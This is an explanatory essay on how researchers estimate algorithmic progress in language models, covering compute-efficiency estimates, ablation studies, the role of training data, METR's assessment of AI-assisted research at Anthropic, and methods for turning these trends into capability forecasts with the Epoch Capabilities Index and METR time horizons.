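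Scher's much higher rate measures how quickly developers can reproduce a known capability with less compute. Forecasters of the most capable systems instead need to know how much the best models would improve if compute stayed the same. Reproducing a capability is often easier than achieving it the first time. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, but someone must build the larger model first. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without necessarily helping anyone reach new ones.

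In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found both slow and fast progress in the same 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the minimum compute used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold over the period. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. But the average efficiency gain across all models, after adjusting for differences between developers, was only 7.5-fold.

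At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to training compute. They calculate that growth in compute could explain the whole improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. But they assume that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 19 times Epoch AI's higher estimate. With that estimate and the same effect of compute on scores, compute would explain about three quarters of the improvement. Compute remained the main factor when they repeated the analysis without the proprietary models whose sizes came from rough outside estimates.

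A high catch-up rate can also result from an inefficient starting point. If a developer reaches a new score with an unusually wasteful training run and a competitor soon matches it with normal methods, the compute needed for that score falls steeply even if nobody has discovered anything. In an extreme case given by Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

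A critic of Scher's analysis argued that it depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used more compute to make up for weak algorithms. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from about 60× to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. Thresholds that didn't involve either model also had rates of 17× to 26×. The critic accepted that the two models weren't the main cause but considered the fall in the average significant for such a small change in the data.

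This reply supports Scher's median much better than it supports the 60× figure, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing models. OpenAI's o1, for instance, probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and perhaps with less compute, but no estimate of its compute was good enough to include. With o1 in the data, the line would start lower and fall less steeply. Scher and the critic made similar predictions of how much the compute needed for a fixed score would fall over the next year, 20× and about 13× respectively.

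### Differences between laboratories

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers differ in efficiency and choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work.

The resulting bias could make estimates of algorithmic progress too low or too high. Developers with better algorithms may also have more data, in which case a researcher will credit the data with some of the algorithms' gains and underestimate algorithmic progress. But a developer with better algorithms may be able to lead the market without adding much data. The researcher will then underestimate the effect of data and overestimate algorithmic progress.

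Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and assuming a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden algorithmic quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the bias depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Real data give some reason to suspect an overestimate. The fitted value of β, the effect of data on loss, is about 0.04, whereas experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithms fixed have found about 0.37. The rate of progress in data efficiency is h/β, so if the fitted β is nine times too small, the estimated rate is nine times too large. This rate is an exponent, so dividing it by nine, from 0.90 to 0.10, reduces progress in data efficiency from 2.5× to 1.1× a year and lengthens the halving time from 9 months to about 7 years.

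Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the difference in β could have other explanations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute it to the range of models they used, most of which lie where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. Their fit implies that loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of compute, close to what Kaplan and colleagues found in their own experiments. Those experiments didn't compare developers, so a low exponent isn't by itself a sign of the bias Whitfill describes, though bias in either direction is still possible.

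Allowing each developer its own level of efficiency should reduce the problem. When Mertens and colleagues did this, they found that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3×. The assumption that all developers are equally efficient is therefore badly wrong. They measured a 7.5× gain between periods whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, or roughly 3.5× a year. But the gain was already complete in the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, so the data show more of a jump than a steady trend. Within companies, models near the top of the range were still 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom after the adjustments. Developers may have taken such differences into account when they chose how much compute to use.

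### Post-training and test scores

Post-training can make the estimates too low or too high. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, so it misses gains such as those from teaching models to reason. For early reasoning models, Ho and Berg (2025) put the gain at roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Newer studies include these gains because they use the scores of finished models, but they usually count only pre-training compute, so the gains appear to have required no extra compute.

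Scher thought that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most models in the data, so leaving it out would make little difference. The omission matters more for models such as Grok 4, whose developer used a lot of compute for post-training. Reasoning models also need more computation for each answer, so some of the compute apparently saved in training is instead used when the model runs. *The Price of Progress* includes the cost of running the model, which may help explain why its estimate is lower than Scher's.

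Developers may also prepare newer models for well-known tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. To check for this, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they don't. Models scored higher on the reported benchmarks by about a fifth of a year's progress, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that preparation for tests doesn't explain most of the measured progress.

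### Working with a range of 2× to 50×

In the February 2026 newsletter, Anson Ho estimated algorithmic progress at about 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho didn't calculate this from a single model and joked about how arbitrary the answer might be. The case for rapid progress is that different methods all give rates of several times a year, but these methods share some weaknesses. For example, Scher and the 2025 paper both rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates, so errors in those estimates would affect both.

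The interval becomes much wider after a few years:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain after three years | Time until a 10²⁶ FLOP model takes 10²³ FLOP | Growth in effective compute over three years, if training compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 10 years | 1,000× |
| 10× | 1,000× | 3 years | 125,000× |
| 50× | 125,000× | 1.8 years | 16 million× |

One rate is unlikely to suit both of the last two columns. Predicting when a known capability will become cheap requires the catch-up rate, while forecasting the best future models requires the rate at the frontier. Using Scher's 60× for the frontier will probably overestimate progress, and using the 2024 study's 2.7× for catch-up will probably underestimate how quickly capabilities spread.

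The catch-up rate matters for laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year and warns that regulators would have to keep lowering such thresholds to cover models of the same capability. They would need to cut them each year to a third of their previous level at the low rate, and to a sixtieth at the high rate. With enough algorithmic progress, developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small for regulators to monitor.

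For other questions, the uncertainty can be large enough to change the answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modeled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers. The model depends mainly on the efficiency of running AI systems, so Tadepalli combined the estimate from *The Price of Progress* with three estimates based on training. The central value was 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×.

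Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, while knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove 24%. Tadepalli therefore doesn't treat 49% as the probability of such an acceleration. Ho's central estimate of 10× is above Tadepalli's whole range, but users can't simply substitute it into the model because it concerns training.

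## Finding out what algorithmic progress consists of

Estimates based on published models show how fast algorithmic efficiency has risen, but not which changes raised it. To find out, researchers train small models with and without an innovation and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. These experiments explain only a small part of the gains estimated from published models. The rest may come from innovations that save more compute in larger models, or from better training data.

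### Removing one innovation at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution. If a model reaches a certain loss with 10¹⁵ FLOP but needs 1.5 × 10¹⁵ without some innovation, that innovation gives a gain of 1.5×.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They trained each version on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. They retuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the weights, because a setting that suits one version can work poorly for another. They then compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved.

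| Newer method | Older method | What it does | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the weights | 1.87× |
| Normalization before each block | Normalization after each block | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.87× |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | Transforms the output of each processing unit | 1.17× |
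| RMSNorm | Layernorm | Simplifies normalization | 1.09× |
| Cosine schedule | Earlier schedules | Changes the learning rate during training | Under 1.05× |

These gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues recreated an early Transformer by reversing four of the innovations at once. The product of the separate gains implied that this model would need 3.43 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They suggest that the parts of a modern model work best together, so replacing one with an older part hurts performance more than it otherwise would. They also found that papers introducing an innovation usually report larger gains than later comparisons do.

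Before the Transformer, leading language models used a design known as long short-term memory, or LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can relate all the tokens in a passage to each other directly. At a loss of 5.3, the modern Transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as the LSTM. For innovations that are hard to test in small models, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies: about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into tokens. The total is

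6.28 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 60

The 22,000× gain implied by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' yearly rate is more than 350 times as large.

### Parallel and diverging curves

The calculation above assumes that an innovation saves the same share of compute at every scale. Whether it does depends on the scaling laws of the old and new designs. Suppose the loss above the floor L∞ follows a power law for each:

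old design: L − L∞ = a·C^(−b)

new design: L − L∞ = a′·C^(−b′)

On logarithmic axes, the horizontal distance between the two lines shows how much more compute the old design needs to match the new one:

gain = (a ÷ a′)^(1/b) × C^(b′/b − 1)

Here C is the compute the new design uses. If the exponents are equal, the lines are parallel and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new design has a larger exponent, the lines diverge and the gain grows with compute.

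To measure the exponents, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11.2 million. The lines for the modern and early Transformers were almost parallel, as were those for AdamW and stochastic gradient descent, but the lines for the LSTM and the modern Transformer diverged. The modern Transformer's advantage was 6.28× at a loss of 5.3, which it reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26× at a loss of 4.4, which it reaches with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6.

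Gundlach and colleagues found one other innovation whose benefit depends on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use extra compute mainly for larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla researchers found that model size and data should increase in equal proportion. Using existing scaling laws, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the benefit of this change is small near the scale Kaplan and colleagues had tested and grows in larger training runs.

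They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they took from the compute trend among notable models for 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer, scaled as Kaplan and colleagues advised | 725× |
| Equal growth of model size and data | 3.7× |
| Other innovations, including mixture-of-experts designs | 2.6× |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 6,930× |

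The total is then only a factor of about 3.2 short of 22,000×, and better data, better tokenization or many small innovations could account for the gap. The two changes that depend on scale supply 89% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude.

### Progress that needs rising compute

If these results hold at large scale, much of what researchers record as algorithmic progress appears only when developers also use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern Transformers whose algorithms stay the same while their compute grows by a factor of 4.2 each year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, but their advantage over Transformers without a mixture-of-experts design stays at 2×, so measured progress is zero. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which older algorithm researchers use as the reference.

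Developers with small compute budgets gained much less. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20×, less than the 32× improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years. Small experiments can also understate how much an innovation helps at larger scales. By their estimates, a laboratory that compared the Transformer with an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have seen a gain of about 6×, and might not have guessed that the gain would exceed 100× at 10²³ FLOP.

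If part of the measured algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs, slower growth in compute would slow that progress too. A forecaster who lowered only the estimate of compute growth would then overestimate growth in effective compute.

### How reliable the extrapolation is

The largest Transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual formula of six FLOP per parameter per token. The estimate for 2023 therefore extends the measured trend by almost five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope has a large effect on the estimate.

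In a later revision of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues raise the Transformer's measured advantage to 7.9× at the higher loss and 29× at the lower one, but reduce the extrapolated total from 6,930× to 3,360×. The advantage now grows 3.7-fold between the two losses instead of 4.1-fold, which helps explain the lower total. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. Scale-dependent gains could therefore explain all of the 22,000× or leave a factor of 45 unexplained.

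Estimates at intermediate scales provide a partial check on the extrapolated curve. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply that the Transformer had an advantage of about 91× at the scale of 2017 models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated 60×, and a 2025 study by Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Both estimates are well above 6.28×, which supports the claim that the advantage grows with scale, but they are below 91×, so the extrapolated curve may rise too steeply.

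Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers had a steeper scaling curve than LSTMs in speech modeling. In machine translation, Bansal and colleagues found little difference between Transformers and Transformer-LSTM hybrids, though they varied the amount of data rather than total compute. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned both designs equally but acknowledge that better settings for large LSTMs could narrow the gap.

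### Speed contests for small models

Public contests also show progress at small scale. In the best known, the NanoGPT speedrun, participants race to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. The starting recipe, an ordinary reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), took 45 minutes in May 2024. By January 2025 the record was under three minutes, a speedup of more than 15× in less than eight months.

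This is much faster than the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found in small models, but the contest measures time, not FLOP. Participants gained partly by keeping the chips busier and using 8-bit numbers, neither of which reduces the number of operations. They also tuned everything for one model size and one target, while the starting recipe was meant for more general use. The contest does show that there can be a lot of room to improve a small model even when everyone uses the same training text, as the rules require.

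Whether such gains carry over to large models again depends on the scaling curves. The contest helped popularize Muon, an optimizer that competes with AdamW. Gundlach and colleagues cite a scaling study in which Muon barely changed the exponent, so its advantage should stay roughly constant as compute grows.

### Better data

Ablations of model design don't test the effect of training data. The essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) cites laboratories' spending on data as evidence for its claim. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labeled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and the essay tentatively attributes most of it to large AI laboratories. This spending suggests that laboratories find such data valuable, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

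*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a direct test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions.

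The 2019 text, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text, UltraFineWeb, comes from a much larger web crawl, from which a trained classifier selected pages likely to improve a model. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly developed model.

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
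|---|---|---|
| Model recipe only | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Data only | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Both | 1.57× | About 15× |

Data therefore gave over three times the gain from model recipes. The researchers consider the two mostly independent, because the sum of a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores at one compute level. But independent gains should multiply to about 44×, almost three times the joint gain implied by the researchers' yearly rate. The newest recipe seems to have added little once the newest data was in place. The scores behind the 88% figure are also less reliable than the scaling curves, because they came from a single training run for each combination, while the curves used at least three.

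The result may not apply to the largest models. Small models have limited capacity, so useless text harms them more, while a large model may benefit from a bigger collection even if its average quality is lower. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which developers must then repeat many times. Improvements in model design have also helped keep large training runs stable and affordable. A small experiment does not measure this benefit, because its runs would have worked without them.

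The choice of test matters too. The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, legal opinions and scientific papers, did worse than OpenWebText on OLMES. The researchers suspect these subjects help little with everyday English questions, and expect a coding test would rank the collections differently. In a larger study that Gundlach and colleagues cite, with runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, the best collection reportedly gave a 10× gain, but most common web collections were within a factor of three of each other.

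Neither experiment tested distillation or synthetic data, which is text written by AI models. Laboratories use synthetic data widely, so the total contribution of data could be larger than 12×, though part of that gain would only move compute to the model that writes the text. Most of the collections tested were selected from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text by filtering it. If synthetic data works less well than new human text, progress from better data could run out.

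The data and scale explanations are compatible, partly because they cover different periods. The Transformer appeared in 2017, so the 2019 starting point already includes the largest gain Gundlach and colleagues identified. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho suggests both that most recent progress might come from better data and that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a few innovations. Ho has broadly accepted the criticism that the 2024 estimate treated gains as equal at every scale.

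Someone who had earlier shared the "mostly data" essay wrote that the essay's title overclaims, in a discussion of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of Gundlach and colleagues' work. The commenter still credited data with a meaningful share but now considered compute the main driver.

### AI assistance at Anthropic

Better algorithms and better data both come from research, and AI systems increasingly help with it. From August to October 2026, METR examined how much this help was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free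 use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall uncertainty was wider, and a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

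The estimate depends on which models the analysis includes. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding newer internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7× to 1.9×. With public models alone, a reader could instead see one large jump and no lasting change in pace. Adding other developers' models lowered METR's estimate to 1.4×. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that the index may understate Anthropic's earlier results, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1× to 2.9×.

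*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP is consistent with the finding on training compute, but is not evidence about the role of AI assistance. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on open-ended work may have differed.

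Outsiders can check little of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important missing evidence in general terms. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend but must largely trust METR's judgment about what caused it. Even full access would not have settled the question, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

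Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. METR's finding about compute concerns training, whereas Tadepalli looks at all the compute that researchers use to develop models, including experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labor here includes work by people and AI systems. If labor doubles and R&D compute stays the same, progress is only 1.46 times as fast, because researchers have more ideas than they can test. If both double, progress doubles, and labor accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand R&D compute in step with AI assistance. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

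This depends on how to count compute that Anthropic added because AI had made its researchers more productive. Someone asking what AI led to might credit AI with that compute too. The distinction matters more to someone asking how to slow AI development. Tadepalli concludes that the result favors rules that restrict R&D compute. Under this model, a laboratory with a fixed amount of R&D compute would need about 3.5 times as much labor to double its pace.

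## Turning input trends into a capability forecast

Forecasters combine the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency to estimate what future models will be able to do. The calculation has five steps:

1. Project training compute.
2. Project algorithmic efficiency.
3. Multiply the two growth factors to get the growth in effective compute.
4. Convert effective compute into a measure of capability.
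5. Repeat the calculation with other plausible inputs to find the range of outcomes.

### Projecting effective compute

Suppose training compute keeps growing 5× a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2020, and efficiency grows 3× a year, close to the three estimates that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares. Effective compute then grows 15× a year, or 3,375× (15³) over three years.

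If efficiency grows 10× a year, effective compute grows 50× a year and 125,000× in three years. The two three-year totals differ by a factor of 37, more than training compute would grow in two years.

### Counting the same gain twice

Multiplying the growth rates of compute and efficiency is safe only if they describe separate gains. They overlap if part of the measured efficiency gain appears only in larger training runs, as experiments on small models suggest for the Transformer. Suppose efficiency grows 3× a year compared with an old design, and half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from larger training runs. Better methods then contribute √3, or about 1.73×, and the 5× growth in compute contributes the other 1.73×.

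If compute continues to grow 5× a year, the total of 15× a year is still correct. If a forecaster expects compute growth to fall to 2× a year but leaves efficiency growth at 3×, the forecast is 6× a year, or 216× over three years. That is too high, because slower compute growth also reduces the contribution of scale to efficiency growth from 1.73× to about 1.27× a year. Effective compute would grow only 4.4× a year, or about 85× over three years.

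Forecasters can also count the gain twice when they convert effective compute into capability. If they measure the effect of compute in a family of modern models, the result already includes the modern design's steeper scaling curve, so they need to measure the efficiency rate against a modern design too. In this example, that rate is only about 1.5× a year, so effective compute grows 7.5× a year, or about 420× in three years. The 3× rate would give 3,375×, which is eight times too high.

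### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The fourth step needs a scale that covers both weak and strong models. Single benchmarks are unsuitable because weak models score near zero on hard tests and strong models get almost everything right on easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this by linking many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind it:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

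C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both measured in ECI points. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes.

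| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Researchers can also use the formula in reverse. If a model scores 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, each result implies a capability of about 150. Epoch AI doesn't know the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes in advance, so it estimates them together with the models' capabilities. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models have been tested on both models' benchmarks.

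The formula doesn't fix the units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives every other model a 90% interval for its position relative to these two. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Epoch AI doesn't use training compute or release dates in the fit, so researchers can study how the index depends on either without assuming the answer.

A single number hides differences between skills. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI, 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Fable led 167 to 164 on a version of the index for software engineering. Equal steps on the scale also may not represent equal improvements. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, the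 way degrees Celsius do for temperature.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, researchers first time people on a set of tasks and then have a model attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write this curve is

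chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the human time and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Take a model with h = 4 hours and β = 1. It should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour. These figures describe the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

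METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure and estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes. They also estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

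The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it sometimes comes from very few people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons are less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time too.

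Long tasks are the hardest to time. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also doesn't always make it harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who includes the easier stretch in a long-run trend may overestimate the pace of later progress.

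The measure may also lose its meaning for very long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) points out that people can usually divide a month of programming into smaller pieces, but that it is nearly impossible to divide an hour of debugging. A group of AI systems that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore complete some much longer projects. Cotra doubts this would work fully, because dividing a project well is itself a long task.

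### From effective compute to capability

Ho and colleagues offer a way to complete the fourth step. On the original scale of their index, capability rises by about 0.168 units each time compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They also compared the index with METR's results and found that

time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median share explained was 62%.

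Together, the two results imply that the time horizon grows as effective compute raised to the power 0.62 (3.69 × 0.168). A tenfold increase in effective compute would make the time horizon about four times as long. The table compares two input-based forecasts with the trend Ho and colleagues measured directly among the most capable models.

| Method | Capability units per year | Growth in time horizon per year | Doubling time |
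|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows 15× a year | 0.45 | 5.4× | 5.0 months |
| Effective compute grows 50× a year | 0.66 | 11× | 3.4 months |
| Measured trend in capability | 0.55 | 7.6× | 4.1 months |

The measured trend lies between the two forecasts, and its 95% interval, 0.45 to 0.67, covers almost the same range. This is a useful check on the arithmetic but weak evidence that the inputs are right, because some estimates of algorithmic progress, including Ho and colleagues' own, use the same capability trend. In these estimates, algorithmic progress is whatever improvement compute doesn't explain, so adding it to the contribution from compute should roughly reproduce the trend.

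The same dependence affects the choice of inputs. If training compute grows 5× a year, Ho and colleagues' alternative estimates lead to these forecasts:

| Models used | Effect of compute | Algorithmic progress per year | Capability units per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 0.60 |
| Average of three Llama families | 0.168 | 6× | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 0.55 |

Algorithmic progress differs by a factor of five between the first and last rows, but the forecasts are almost the same because each pair of inputs has to reproduce the same past trend. A forecaster who took the two inputs from different rows could be badly wrong. Combining an effect of 0.20 with algorithmic progress of 20× would give 0.92 units a year, while 0.12 with 4× would give 0.36.

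The last step is to estimate the range of outcomes. Forecasters often do this by simulation, drawing each input at random from its plausible range and repeating the calculation thousands of times. If compute grows 4× to 6× a year and algorithmic progress is 2× to 50× a year, the 80% interval for growth in effective compute over three years is about 1,000× to 16 million×. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress accounts for about 99% of the variance on a logarithmic scale.

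With the effect of compute fixed at 0.168, the time horizon would grow between 70× and 29,000× over the same three years. Much of that range is unrealistic, because if efficiency had been growing 50× a year, compute would probably have a smaller effect on capability than 0.168. A simulation should therefore sample efficiency growth and the effect of compute jointly.

### Extending the capability trend directly

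A forecaster can also skip the inputs and extend a line through past capability scores. This avoids errors in estimates of training compute, efficiency and the effect of each on capability. But the forecaster assumes that whatever caused past progress will continue at the same rate. To predict what would happen with half the investment or a limit on training compute, the forecaster needs a model that includes the inputs.

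In late 2025, Ho and colleagues made a direct forecast by extending their trend three years, to about 4.4 units in October 2028. They converted this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These are apparently weeks of 168 hours, because their formula converts 4.4 units to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of continuous time but 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Reading the forecast as 17 working weeks would underestimate the time horizon by a factor of four.

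Direct forecasts depend heavily on which past data the trend line is fitted to. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year. Among models without this kind of reasoning, the rate is 6 points a year. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September 2026, the faster rate gives 194 after two years and the slower one gives 178. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 186 and a slope of 0.1, the expected score would be 69% for a model at 194 and 31% for a model at 178.

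The effect on time horizons is larger because growth compounds. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) gave a doubling time of about 210 days for the whole record, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. The table extends each trend for two years from a time horizon of 27 hours.

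| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 11× | 290 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 15× | 420 hours |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 42× | 1,150 hours |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 102× | 2,700 hours |

The first forecast is about seven working weeks, and the last is well over a working year. Longer periods include more models, so one unusual result has less influence, but they can hide a real change in pace by averaging over it. Shorter periods show such a change sooner but are more sensitive to individual models and to the choice of tasks.

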